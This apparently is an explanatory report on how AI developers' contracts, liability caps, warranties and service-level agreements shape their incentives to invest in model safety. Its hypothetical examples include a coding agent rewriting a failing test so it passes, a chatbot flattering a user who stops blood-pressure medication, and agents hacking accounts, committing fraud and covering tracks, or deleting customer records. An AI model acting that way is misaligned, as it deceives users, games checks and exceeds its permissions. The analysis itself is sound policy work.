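# Safety Incentives in Enterprise AI Contracts and Consumer AI Products

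## How AI is sold to businesses and to the public, and what makes a seller invest in safety

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose AI models and sell access to them to both businesses and the public. These models write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. A bank may sign a negotiated contract for much the same model that a student uses on a phone for $20 a month or for free. The bank and the student differ in how likely they are to notice when the model fails, what they can claim from the seller and how easily they can switch to another one. These differences affect safety because the seller spends money to test a model and restrict what it does, and recovers that money only if failures would otherwise have cost it money.

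A developer is a company that trains a model and sells access to it. A deployer is a business that uses a developer's model in its own work or in a product for its customers.

### Routes to market

Members of the public mostly use these models through consumer apps such as ChatGPT or Claude, under standard terms that nobody negotiates. Businesses can buy a subscription to a similar app for their staff, usually with administrator controls and a separate contract. They can also connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests to the model and receive its replies. A deployer can use the API to build a product for its own customers, such as an airline's refund chatbot. The airline's passengers then use the developer's model without buying anything from the developer, and often without knowing its name.

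According to InterCapital's investor guide *Meet the father of Claude*, Anthropic sells its Claude models through an API whose customers pay per token (a word or piece of a word), contracts with large businesses for reserved capacity, and subscriptions for individuals, such as Claude Pro at $20 a month. The routes overlap. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that individuals and enterprises both pay for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the research firm Sacra notes that programmers can reach Claude through cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock as well as directly from Anthropic. In Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, analysts warn that Claude may also turn up inside platforms that companies already use, whether they chose it or not.

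Developers usually sell the same model, or the same small family of models at different prices, through every route. Training is expensive, so they have little reason to repeat it for each class of buyer. When engineers retrain a model to stop it inventing test results for a corporate client, a student using the phone app gets the correction too. Some fixes don't carry over, because each route has its own software around the model, including standing instructions, filters and monitoring. A filter that runs only in the consumer app doesn't help a deployer on the API. Flaws can also spread between routes, so a model trained to please app users may flatter a company's analysts.

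### Misaligned behaviour

Misaligned behaviour means a model doing something that its developer and user did not want, such as deceiving the user, cheating on a task or exceeding its permissions. A server outage does not count, and neither does a fraud in which the model does what a criminal asks. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) discusses developers' liability using three imagined cases, only one of which is plainly misaligned behaviour. In that case, an innocent user asks a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. In the other two, a computer worm escapes from a developer's own tests, and a criminal uses a model to write a worm.

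For example, a software firm might ask a coding agent (a model that can edit files and run programs by itself) to repair a billing function that fails a test. The agent might instead rewrite the test so that it passes, without fixing the function. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task. The firm may find out when a colleague reviews the change, or months later when customers complain about wrong bills.

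A consumer might tell a chatbot that they feel fine and plan to stop taking their blood-pressure tablets, and the chatbot might congratulate them. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. It is harder to catch than the altered test because the user liked the answer. If the user had a stroke a year later, few people would connect it to the conversation.

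### The incentive calculation

More spending on safety is not always better, because at some point another million dollars buys almost no reduction in risk. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, therefore sets the social goal as the lowest total of spending on care and expected harm. For an AI developer, let x be its yearly spending on safety, p(x) the chance of a harmful failure that year, which falls as x rises, and H the harm that the failure does, whoever suffers it. Society wants the lowest value of

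x + p(x)H.

The developer has a different sum to look at. A failure costs it money only if someone notices the harm and traces it to the developer, which happens with probability d. It then faces a legal payment, L, and loses business worth R as customers leave. A developer that cares only about money minimises

x + p(x)d(L + R).

Most of the tools that buyers and lawmakers use to discipline a seller change one of these three quantities. Contract terms mainly change L. A warranty raises L by entitling the buyer to a remedy if a promise about the product is broken. An indemnity, a promise to cover another party's costs when a third party makes a claim, also raises L. A liability cap lowers L by limiting how much one party can owe the other. A service-level agreement (SLA) gives the buyer bill credits when measured service, such as uptime, falls short. Product liability law can make a seller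 pay for injury from a defective product, with or without a contract. Due diligence, the checks a buyer makes before signing, can lose the seller business even before any harm has happened.

Some illustrative numbers, all in millions of dollars, give a sense of how far apart the two sums can lie. Suppose p(x) = 0.2e^(−x/5). With no safety spending the chance of a failure is 20% a year, and every 3.5 of spending halves it. Write S for the cost that the decision-maker counts: H for society, d(L + R) for the developer. Another dollar of spending is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a dollar of expected cost. At spending x the saving per dollar is 0.04S × e^(−x/5), and setting that equal to 1 gives

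x = 5 ln(S/25).

The formula holds when S is above 25. At 25 or below, even the first dollar spent saves at most a dollar, so it is best to spend nothing. If the true harm is 200, the results are as follows.

| Cost counted (S) | Best spending (x) | Yearly chance of failure | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10.4 | 2.5% | 15.4 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 10% | 23.5 |
| 25 or less | 0 | 20% | 40 |

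If a developer faced a 50% chance of detection, a legal payment of 60 and lost business of 40, S would be 50. A liability cap that cut the legal payment to 10 would lower S to 25, and the developer would stop spending on safety altogether. Without the cap, a fall in the chance of detection from 50% to 25% would have the same result.

These figures are hypothetical. The sudden stop at 25 comes from the curve chosen for p(x). If the very first dollars reduced risk enormously, spending would shrink towards zero without reaching it. The calculation also leaves out regulation and the convictions of the people who run the company, either of which could push spending above what financial considerations alone would justify.

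A developer can also spend too much on safety. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) collects cases in which sales collapsed after bad news. The painkiller Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. Audi's sales dropped by 69% after reports of cars that accelerated by themselves, although a US study later attributed the acceleration to driver error. Lost business on that scale can exceed the harm. With S at 400, the developer in the example would spend 13.9, more than the 10.4 that society wants. But Polinsky and Shavell expect buyers to react much less when losses are small, rare, slow to appear, hard to trace or concealed. A developer could therefore overspend on preventing failures that make the news while spending nothing to prevent failures that nobody traces to it.

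Because one model serves several markets, the developer can add up what it stands to lose in each. Suppose a failure would cost it 20 in the business market and 20 in the consumer market, after allowing for the chance of detection, and the same safety work lowers the risk equally in both. Neither market alone would justify any safety spending, but the combined loss, S, is 40, which makes the best spending about 2.35.

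Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, study industries such as drugs, cars and aircraft, where a firm pays for safety research once, however many units it later sells. The more units the firm expects to sell, the more it gains from making each one safer. In their model, extra competitors can reduce safety because each firm sells less and so gains less from the research. When products are close substitutes and buyers can see which is safer, firms also spend on safety to take customers from each other, which works against this effect.

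### When buyers know the risk

In the standard economic argument, a law that makes a developer pay for more of the harm need not make it spend more on safety. The argument goes back to *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960), which imagines a cattle-raiser whose herd strays onto a neighbouring farmer's crops. Adding a third steer destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he pays $3 in damages for keeping the steer. If he isn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he gives up that money by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it earns more than $3, so the law decides who pays whom without changing the size of the herd.

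Coase did not think this described the real world, because it assumes that bargaining costs nothing. In practice, people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. A bank and an AI developer can absorb these costs in a large deal, but it would make no sense for a consumer or the developer to bear them over a $20 subscription.

However, a buyer and a seller already have one bargain between them, the price. *Liability rules and income distribution in product liability* (Hamada, 1976), one of the early economic papers on product liability, assumes that consumers know the risk perfectly. A worked example from *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) illustrates the consequences of that assumption. A product costs 10 to make and may cause its buyer a loss of 100. The firm can spend an extra 2 per unit on care, which cuts the chance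 of the loss from 9% to 3%.

Suppose first that the law imposes no liability. A careless firm can charge 10, but a buyer who knows the risk adds the expected loss of 9, so the full price is 19. A careful firm charges 12 and the buyer adds an expected loss of 3, so the full price is 15 and the careless firm loses its customers. Now suppose that firms must pay for every loss. The careful firm charges 15 to cover the damages it expects to pay, and the buyer adds nothing. The full price is still 15, and the firm takes the same care as before.

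If the law reduces L in the developer's sum, R rises by the same amount, because an informed buyer pays that much less. The developer therefore counts the whole of H. Detection after the event is also no longer important, since the buyer has deducted the expected loss before anything goes wrong. Daughety and Reinganum get the same result in algebra, and also find that under these ideal conditions having no liability at all is the better rule, because lawsuits cost money.

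Shavell argues that commercial customers often know the risks fairly accurately because they buy repeatedly, in large quantities and in a calculating way, whereas a typical consumer does none of this for most products. In one of Shavell's examples, buyers of commercial freezers have a good idea how often the freezers break down, so they have little need of liability.

Developers replace general-purpose AI models often, so a buyer's experience with the old version is a weak guide to the new one. Even a large bank may know only about as much about a model's hidden behavior as consumers know about the risks of drugs or cars, which Shavell considers limited because buyers cannot understand how such products work. So although the argument that informed buyers give sellers a reason to invest in safety is stronger for businesses than for the public, it is probably not strong for either when the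 failure is unfamiliar.

### Hidden risks and harm to outsiders

Without liability, a careful firm in Shavell's example charges 12 and a careless one charges 10. If buyers cannot tell the two apart, the careful firm loses sales to the careless one, so no firm takes care. Sensible buyers will expect this and pay less for every firm's product, so a firm still gains nothing by being careful. Liability restores the incentive because damages depend on the harm and not on what the buyer could see. A careless firm that has to pay for every loss must charge 19, and the careful one undercuts it at 15.

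Buyers could ask for a warranty instead, but only against dangers they suspect. Shavell imagines electric pencil sharpeners that occasionally throw off slivers of wood. Buyers who think this never happens will pay nothing extra for a warranty against it, so manufacturers don't offer one and have too little reason to prevent the slivers. By the same reasoning, a company that believes coding agents never tamper with tests will readily sign a contract that excludes claims for tampering.

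Sellers might also reveal the risk themselves. If they could do so credibly and at no cost, the safest seller would disclose in order to charge more, then the next safest would do the same, and so on until buyers could identify the least safe seller by its silence. Daughety and Reinganum trace this idea to two papers from 1981, and add that when disclosure costs money, the less safe sellers don't disclose.

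An AI developer must also discover a risk before it can address it. Under the negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care. Shavell describes a perverse effect of this rule: a firm that starts to investigate a danger may create evidence that it could have done something about it. For example, a developer that tests for sycophancy and finds some has a record that an injured user's lawyer could ask for, which it wouldn't have if it had never run the test.

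Liability also depends on tracing the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that when a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system.

When the harm falls on outsiders, even a fully informed buyer has no reason to count it as part of the price. If a passer-by bears the loss of 100, the buyer will choose the careless product at 10 over the careful one at 12. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends fraudulent emails, steals strangers' identities and covers its tracks. A harmed user can move to a competitor or demand compensation, but the strangers bought nothing and have no business to take elsewhere. Unless the developer's own customers leave in protest, R is therefore close to zero, and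 the developer counts the harm only as far as the law makes it pay.

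## Warranties, indemnities and liability caps in business and consumer terms

When a model's misbehaviour costs a paying customer money, the legal payment, L, depends first on the contract, which sets out the developer's promises, the losses the developer must pay for and the most it can owe in total. Large buyers often negotiate their own terms and keep them confidential. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the standard terms that apply to everyone else.

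### The published terms

In the May 2025 version of its *Services Agreement*, OpenAI promises businesses that its services will match the documentation, while Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain no promise about performance. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) give American consumers no warranty.

| | OpenAI, business | Anthropic, business | OpenAI, consumer | Anthropic, consumer |
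|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Services match their documentation in all material respects; otherwise "as is" | None on performance; "as is" | None; "as is" | None; "as is" |
| Liability cap | Past 12 months' fees | Past 12 months' fees | Past 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Past six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Indemnities | None listed | None listed |
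| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, including lost profits, with exceptions such as gross negligence and breaches of security or confidentiality | Indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue and data | Indirect losses, including lost profits and data | Damages of every kind, direct ones included |
| Developer's indemnity | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims | None | None |
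| Customer's indemnity | Claims over misuse, the customer's own applications and its content | Claims over the customer's inputs and misuse | None, unless the user is a business | Claims related to the user's use of the service, among others |
| Disputes | Arbitration | Arbitration, no class actions | Arbitration with a 30-day opt-out, no class actions | San Francisco courts |

According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, OpenAI has since replaced the May 2025 agreement with one that took effect on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas's machine-written summary lists the same cap, the same exclusion of lost profits, an intellectual-property indemnity and compulsory arbitration. It doesn't mention the warranty, but businesses probably still have it, because OpenAI repeats it word for word in a version for US government buyers that was approved on 30 April 2026.

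The consumer caps are small. A free user of either service can recover at most $100. Someone who pays $20 a month for six months of Claude Pro can recover at most $120, and someone who pays OpenAI the same price for a year can recover at most $240. Anthropic's consumer terms exclude all damages before they mention a cap, so the cap matters only for losses that the law doesn't let Anthropic exclude. Both companies apply their limits only as far as the law allows, and courts might not let a disclaimer block a claim for personal injury.

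OpenAI requires consumers to use arbitration, a private hearing before a neutral decision-maker instead of a court, unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account. They can still use a small claims court, but they cannot join a class action, in which one case settles many people's claims. Few people would spend weeks pursuing $240 on their own. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers bring similar claims, the arbitration service handles them in batches of up to 50, with one set of fees per batch. Without batching, a company facing thousands of claims might owe separate fees for each, so batching reduces the pressure that many small claims could put on it.

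Anthropic's consumer terms have no arbitration clause and do not rule out class actions. This could matter more than whether liability is capped at six or twelve months' fees. If a flaw harmed a million free users and a court let them sue together, a cap of $100 each would still allow damages of up to $100 million. The users would need legal grounds and proof of their losses, which would be hard to supply for something like bad advice.

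European consumers have much stronger rights. OpenAI promises in its *Europe Terms of Use* to provide its services with reasonable skill and care, and it lets users sue in their local courts. The terms also acknowledge that consumers in the European Economic Area have a legal guarantee covering the services. The $100 cap applies only to people who use the services for business.

### What a documentation warranty covers

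OpenAI's warranty would help a business with some failures. If the documentation describes a feature for searching a customer's files and it doesn't work, OpenAI has broken the warranty. The warranty is harder to apply to the coding agent that rewrites a failing test, because the agent accepted the files, ran the programs and returned code, as described. Unless the documentation also says the agent won't change tests, the customer can't show that OpenAI broke the warranty.

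OpenAI also disclaims responsibility for "customer content". OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an earlier version of the agreement, define this as both the customer's inputs and the model's outputs. The contract therefore treats a model's answer as the customer's own content, and the customer is solely responsible for checking it. Anthropic likewise leaves customers to decide whether an output suits their purpose, and requires them to warn their own users against relying on factual claims without checking them.

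In OpenAI's agreement, the same definition affects who pays when a third party sues. A business must cover OpenAI's costs from claims related to customer content or to applications it has built. If an airline's chatbot misled a passenger and the passenger sued OpenAI, OpenAI could ask the airline to pay. Anthropic's business indemnity is narrower, since it covers the customer's inputs and breaches of the usage rules but doesn't explicitly cover outputs. The difference may be small in practice, because almost any output relates to some input.

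A documentation warranty can also discourage a developer from describing a model's behaviour. If OpenAI wrote that its coding agent never edits tests without permission, it might have to pay whenever the agent did so. If it wrote nothing, or wrote that the agent sometimes edits tests, it would owe nothing under the warranty. A buyer who wants an enforceable promise about behaviour would do better to put it in the order form. In OpenAI's government version, the order form overrides the standard agreement where the two conflict.

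### What a customer can recover

Suppose a company pays $1.2 million a year for a model, and a failure costs it $30 million, made up of $27 million in lost profits and $3 million in repairs and staff time. Both developers' business terms exclude lost profits, which leaves $3 million. The cap then limits recovery to the past twelve months' fees of $1.2 million, or 4% of the loss. If the failure happens three months into the contract, the customer has paid only $300,000 and can recover 1%. An arbitrator might treat some of the lost profits as direct losses, but the cap would still apply to the award.

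The customer would often get less, because it has to prove that the developer broke a promise or was negligent, and then pay for the arbitration. Anthropic makes so few promises about its model that a business would probably have to argue negligence, and Anthropic's terms apply the cap to negligence claims too.

OpenAI's business agreement lifts both the liability cap and the exclusion of lost profits in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A customer might allege gross negligence, roughly an extreme lack of care, if OpenAI released an agent without a warning after its own evaluations had shown that the agent often tampered with tests. This gives OpenAI a strong reason to fix or disclose the dangers it finds. It also worsens the problem Shavell described under the negligence rule, because a developer that never ran the evaluations would have left less evidence against itself. Anthropic's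 business terms have no such exception, although the law may impose one.

Under the exception for security, a business can claim lost profits if OpenAI breaks its security commitments, but the twelve-month cap still applies unless the breach was also grossly negligent or wilful. Under that cap, the company in the example could still recover at most $1.2 million.

A developer's total liability under these caps grows with the number of customers. Suppose it has 100 customers like this one and a flaw in the shared model costs each of them $30 million. The total harm is $3 billion, but the caps come to $120 million. If the chance of detection is 50% and no customer leaves, the developer counts a cost, S, of $60 million. In the numerical example from the first section, its best safety spending in millions of dollars is 5 ln(S/25), so it would spend $4.4 million and accept an 8.3% chance of failure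 each year. If it had to count the full $3 billion, it would spend $23.9 million and reduce the chance to below 0.2%.

The contracts therefore give a developer some reason, though far too little, to prevent flaws that affect many customers at once. A failure that affects only one customer would add at most $1.2 million to the developer's liability, too little to justify any safety spending in this example. Losing customers may matter more, because if all 100 left, the developer would lose $120 million of revenue every year, as much as it could owe under all the caps combined.

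### How typical these terms are

*Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article by Mack on Stanford Law School's website, compares AI vendors' contracts with those for other online software. It uses 2025 figures from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts.

| Share of contracts in which | AI vendors | Other online software |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
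| The vendor caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| The contract caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| The vendor commits to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack describes the AI contracts as a sampling from various vendors, but doesn't say how many there were or how TermScout chose them. If the vendors were unrepresentative, the comparisons could be misleading whatever the sample size. With random selection, the 25-point warranty gap would be convincing even with only 50 AI contracts, because it would be almost five times the standard error, the usual measure of how far a sample varies by chance. The seven-point difference in vendors' caps would be only about one and a half times the standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

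TermScout also has a commercial interest, because it sells certificates of fairness and benefits if buyers think ordinary contracts are unfair. In *The AI Deal Bottleneck*, Mack, its chief executive, promotes certification as a signal of maturity and transparency to buyers. An independent count would be more persuasive, though this interest is no reason to think that TermScout miscounted.

Software contracts normally cap liability at a year's fees. Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) covers 16,140 signed agreements from 2,223 companies, including non-disclosure agreements and contracts with early users. In the report, 96% of agreements for online software cap liability at one times the fees. Companies that use Common Paper start from its standard template, which may explain some of this uniformity. The figures are still useful because they describe the terms companies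 agreed to after any negotiation.

Buyers have won some exceptions to liability caps. The share of software agreements with at least one kind of uncapped claim rose from 1.1% in the year to June 2025 to 10.2% in the following year, but most of these exceptions concern extreme conduct such as gross negligence, wilful misconduct and fraud. Meanwhile, vendors have been shifting responsibility for the model's errors to customers. Common Paper reports new clauses that make the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of AI outputs, or that hold it responsible because it controls how the AI behaves. About one in five agreements now change the standard terms on AI, up from under 4% in 2024.

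The same pattern holds for programming tools. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 policy documents for nine AI coding products. Two researchers coded the documents separately, then settled ambiguous cases together. The providers consistently gave users rights in the generated code and made them responsible for its correctness and legality. The providers varied more in who had to pay when someone sued. Replit, for example, requires users to cover any loss it suffers from their use of its platform.

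### Warranties as signals of quality

In *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (1977), Michael Spence showed how a warranty can signal qualities of a product that buyers cannot observe. Suppose one developer's agent causes a serious failure in 2% of contracts and another's in 10%, and each failure costs the buyer 100. A full warranty would cost the first developer an average of 2 per contract and the second 10. If offering the warranty let either charge 6 more, the first would gain 4 per contract and the second would lose 4, so only the first would offer it, and buyers could infer that its agent was safer.

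In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Sanford Grossman (1981) extended the argument about voluntary disclosure of risks to warranties. Sellers would offer warranties one after another, starting with those whose products were best, until only the worst offered none. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that every developer except the least reliable would promise that its model will behave well and pay when it doesn't.

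OpenAI and Anthropic make no such promise in their standard terms. Grossman's result assumes that courts can cheaply verify that a product failed and that the buyer doesn't affect the chance of failure. Neither condition holds well for AI. The customer chooses the agent's instructions and permissions, and the two sides could argue for months about whether the agent had permission to edit a test. A developer with a very reliable model might still refuse to offer a warranty, because it would have to pay for its customers' carelessness as well as its own mistakes.

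Signalling also doesn't explain well why OpenAI's terms vary between customers. OpenAI gives businesses a documentation warranty, gives American consumers none and promises European consumers reasonable skill and care, although all three can use much the same model. If the terms signalled the model's quality, they shouldn't depend on who the buyer is or where they live. European consumer law better explains the European terms. OpenAI's business warranty is also weak evidence that its models behave better than Anthropic's, because it is only a promise about documentation.

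A signal might still work. A developer that could measure how often its agent exceeded its permissions, and prove each breach from the logs, could offer to pay buyers for each one. Matching that offer would be expensive for a rival whose agent exceeded its permissions more often. The offer would benefit the developer only if buyers were worried about such breaches.

### Warranties as a division of care

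George Priest (1981) offered another explanation in *A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty*. Both the seller and the buyer can prevent failures, the seller by building the product well and the buyer by using it sensibly. Priest argued that a warranty covers the failures the seller can prevent or insure against more cheaply than the buyer can, and leaves the rest to the buyer. A refrigerator maker might cover a faulty compressor but not the food that spoils, because it can't know how much each buyer's food is worth.

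Many of the business terms fit this theory. A customer drafting party invitations can pay the same price per token as a lender approving loans. The lender knows what a mistake would cost and can have a person make the final decision. If the developer had to cover lost profits, it would have to raise prices for everyone, and people writing invitations would in effect pay for the lender's insurance. OpenAI accepts somewhat more responsibility for security, which it controls and its customers cannot easily inspect.

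The theory fits hidden misbehaviour less well. A customer can review an agent's work but cannot retrain the model. Suppose 1,000 customers each spent $50,000 a year looking for tampered tests, when the developer could remove the model's tendency to tamper for $5 million. Together the customers would spend $50 million a year, ten times the developer's cost, for a worse result. By Priest's reasoning, the developer should bear the risk. The gap is smaller if customers would review the code for ordinary bugs anyway, since only the extra work counts. But it grows as agents do longer tasks, because there is more to review.

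OpenAI's *Service terms* (updated November 2026) make users responsible for the actions that its agents take on their behalf, including purchases. Users must also set limits and provide oversight suited to the task. Holding users responsible is reasonable when they give an agent a credit card and vague instructions, but harder to justify when the agent disobeys clear instructions, especially as people buy agents largely to avoid supervising the work. Treude similarly criticizes the terms of coding products for treating whatever an agent does as an extension of the user's intent, however much the agent did by itself.

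Priest was partly responding to an older view that sellers with market power impose one-sided terms on buyers who cannot refuse them. Common Paper's figures count against this as a full explanation, because most of its 2,223 companies are unlikely to have much market power, yet nearly all of their software agreements use the same cap. Buyers' power may still explain some exceptions. OpenAI's contract for the US government does not require customers to cover OpenAI's legal costs or go to arbitration, and its cap does not apply to fraud, or to injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence. But the contract refers disputes to a federal statute and adapts other clauses to procurement rules, so these exceptions may reflect what the law requires of federal contracts more than what a large private buyer could win. Even the government accepted the same documentation warranty and the same cap for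 most other claims.

### Why copyright is different

Both developers take on one large risk for their business customers. If a publisher sues a customer because a model's output copied a protected book, the developer will defend the case and pay the damages, subject to some conditions. Both cover claims about outputs. Anthropic also covers claims about its training data, and OpenAI also covers claims that its services infringe. Neither applies its liability cap to these claims, so the company that could recover at most $1.2 million of a $30 million loss from misbehaviour could have the developer pay all of a $30 million copyright judgment.

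In the TermScout data that Mack reports, only 33% of AI vendors indemnify customers against intellectual-property claims. Thoughtriver's July 2026 guide, *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts*, lists training-data indemnities, accuracy warranties and liability for hallucinations (false statements that a model generates) among the terms still in dispute.

Control over the cause partly explains why developers cover copyright claims but not misbehaviour. The developer chose the training data, and customers can't inspect it, so under Priest's theory the developer bears the risk. But the developer also did the training that made an agent deceptive or prone to cheating, and customers can't inspect that either. If control were the whole explanation, developers would cover at least some misbehaviour too.

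Indemnifying customers against copyright claims also costs a developer less than it seems to. A publisher that objects to the training data can sue the developer directly, so the developer has to prepare a defence whether or not it has promised to protect its customers. Under both agreements, the indemnity also lets the developer choose the lawyers and run the customer's defence, with some limits on what it can settle without the customer's consent. This protects the developer from a customer that defends a case badly and sets a damaging precedent. A developer would gain much less from controlling a dispute about one customer's billing software.

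A third party's lawsuit gives the developer and the customer a clear event and a definite sum. Anthropic pays what a court orders, or what an arbitrator awards under a settlement that Anthropic has approved. But when a model's bad advice costs the customer money, the customer decides what to claim, and the developer may doubt the amount and the cause.

Mack reports that vendors blame the shortage of warranties on the randomness of AI. Randomness alone doesn't justify the shortage, since car engines also fail at random and manufacturers still guarantee them. Manufacturers can do this because they know roughly how many engines will fail, and the failures rarely happen all at once. An AI developer releases new models frequently and may not know how often the latest one will misbehave, and one flaw could affect every customer at once. TermScout's *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet). Here's Why*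 gives a similar reason for not rating contract terms on AI: they often deal with risks that people don't yet understand. However, the two developers accepted copyright liability, which was also uncertain and could also affect every customer at once.

Buyer demand may therefore be an important part of the explanation. Copyright lawsuits against AI developers were already public, so a company lawyer could name the danger and ask for protection. By Shavell's argument about warranties, buyers don't ask for protection against dangers they don't suspect. This could explain why standard terms include nothing about agents tampering with tests. It doesn't explain the lack of cover for hallucinations, which buyers know about and vendors have answered with more disclaimers. The more likely reason for that gap is the cost of covering very different losses across many customers.

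### Conditions on the copyright indemnity

Developers can attach conditions to an indemnity so that it also rewards careful use. Under its service terms, OpenAI won't cover a copyright claim over an output if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant citation, filtering or safety features. Nor will it cover a customer who knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, or who had no right to use the inputs. It doesn't cover experimental products. Anthropic has similar exclusions for inputs, outputs that the customer modifies and knowing infringement, but its indemnity clause doesn't mention filters.

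A condition on filters gives customers a reason to leave them on, since they could lose unlimited cover by turning one off. The developer has a reason to make the filters work, because it pays for the copying they miss. But the condition could also weaken the developer's incentive. If a filter blocks too much legitimate work, customers may switch it off and lose their cover, so a bad filter could save the developer money on claims.

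The terms alone do not show whether the condition has changed anyone's safeguards. Answering that would require figures from before and after OpenAI offered the indemnity, covering how many customers kept the filters on and how often the models reproduced protected text. Even a clear improvement might have come from the lawsuits, since OpenAI had reason to prevent copying before it promised to pay for its customers' cases.

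A developer could use the same design for misbehaviour by agents. It might cover third parties' claims when an agent exceeded its written permissions, provided the customer had kept the activity logs and left the approval prompts on. The logs would help establish what happened, and the conditions would address the worry about careless customers. Mack suggests warranties that vary with the complexity of the task, backed by insurance or remedies such as retraining the model. Contracts that treat an agent as an outsourced service could include similar promises. The developer would still have to estimate how often its agents exceed their permissions, which would give it a financial reason to find out.

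## What service-level agreements measure and what they leave out

Under a service-level agreement (SLA), a customer only has to show that the measured service fell short to get a set percentage off its bill. To recover money under a warranty, it would have to prove that the seller broke a promise and show what that cost. Google and OpenAI both offer SLAs to business customers. These agreements cover whether the model replies, and sometimes how quickly, but not whether it behaves well.

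### Google's SLA for Gemini

Google sells its Gemini models to businesses through Google Cloud. It promises 99.5% uptime each month in its *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last modified on 30 June 2026.

Google calculates uptime from its servers' error codes. When a customer's program sends a request, the server returns a status code, and any code in the 500s means the server failed. If more than 5% of valid requests fail this way for at least five minutes in a row, those minutes count as downtime. The 99.5% uptime target allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month.

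| Monthly uptime | Downtime in a 30-day month | Credit | Credit on a $100,000 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% or more | Up to 3.6 hours | None | $0 |
| 99.0% to under 99.5% | 3.6 to 7.2 hours | 10% | $10,000 |
| 95.0% to under 99.0% | 7.2 to 36 hours | 25% | $25,000 |
| Under 95.0% | More than 36 hours | 50% | $50,000 |

A customer with a $100,000 monthly bill and 98% uptime can get $25,000 off future bills if it asks within 30 days and sends log files showing when the service was down. The credit is the only remedy for a missed target, so a retailer that lost $400,000 of orders during the outage could not claim the rest of its loss.

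Suppose the same customer tells an agent built on Gemini to remove duplicate records, and the agent deletes the records of 40,000 active customers. If Google's servers returned a normal response to every request, uptime for the month was 100% and the customer gets no credit. It also pays for the tokens the agent used to delete the records. The customer could still bring a claim under its main contract, because the sole-remedy clause covers only missed targets, but any liability cap would apply.

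The SLA also misses some outages. A service would have a perfect record if it failed 4% of requests all month, or if it went down completely for four minutes every hour, which would make it unavailable for 6.7% of the month. Codes in the 400s don't count either, including 429, which means the customer has sent too many requests. In a thread active in October 2026 on Google's developer forum, a customer complained of many 429 errors despite paying for priority.

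The 19 May 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)* set an uptime target of 99.5% for every model. Six weeks later, Google cut the target to 95% for models it designates for "shorter availability". A customer using one of those models would get no credit at 98% uptime.

### OpenAI, commercetools and consumers

OpenAI makes stronger promises to large customers that pay in advance. Under its *Scale Tier for API Customers*, a business buys a fixed number of tokens per minute for at least 30 days and gets 99.9% uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month. OpenAI also promises a minimum speed. For GPT-5.5, the median speed over five minutes should exceed 50 tokens a second 99% of the time.

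Customers outside this scheme get fewer guarantees. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* describes a pay-per-use option for faster replies, which has no speed guarantee for the newer GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-5.6 and earlier models, some enterprise contracts provide credits when OpenAI misses its speed targets. OpenAI's help page *Is there an SLA for latency guarantees on the various engines?* tells API customers that the company "will be publishing SLAs" and refers them to a page showing current and past uptime.

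The *Standard Service Level Agreement for AI Agents* from commercetools, a software company that serves online shops, sets a 99.0% availability target. An agent counts as available if it accepts a properly formed request and returns a reply in the agreed format without a server error. The company says availability "does not cover output correctness, task success, or latency", so an agent could put the wrong price on every product in a shop and still meet the target.

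The same SLA excludes changes in the behaviour of other companies' AI models. If a developer's update made the agent less reliable, the shop could not count on a credit from commercetools, and the developer's own SLA would probably cover only server errors. But commercetools states the exclusion openly, which warns buyers to check the agent's work themselves.

Consumers generally get no SLA. In the consumer terms that ConductAtlas records, OpenAI declines to promise that its services will be "uninterrupted, accurate or error free". A consumer can check the status page during an outage and cancel the subscription afterwards. The lack of credits matters little, since even 25% off a $20 subscription would be $5. These standard SLAs give businesses no more recourse for bad model behavior than consumers have.

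### Measured and unmeasured work

An uptime promise could also make behaviour worse by drawing effort away from improving it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies how people divide their effort when an employer can measure only part of their work. In one example, a homeowner can see whether a builder finishes on time but cannot easily measure attention to detail. A bonus for finishing on time gives the builder a reason to neglect the details.

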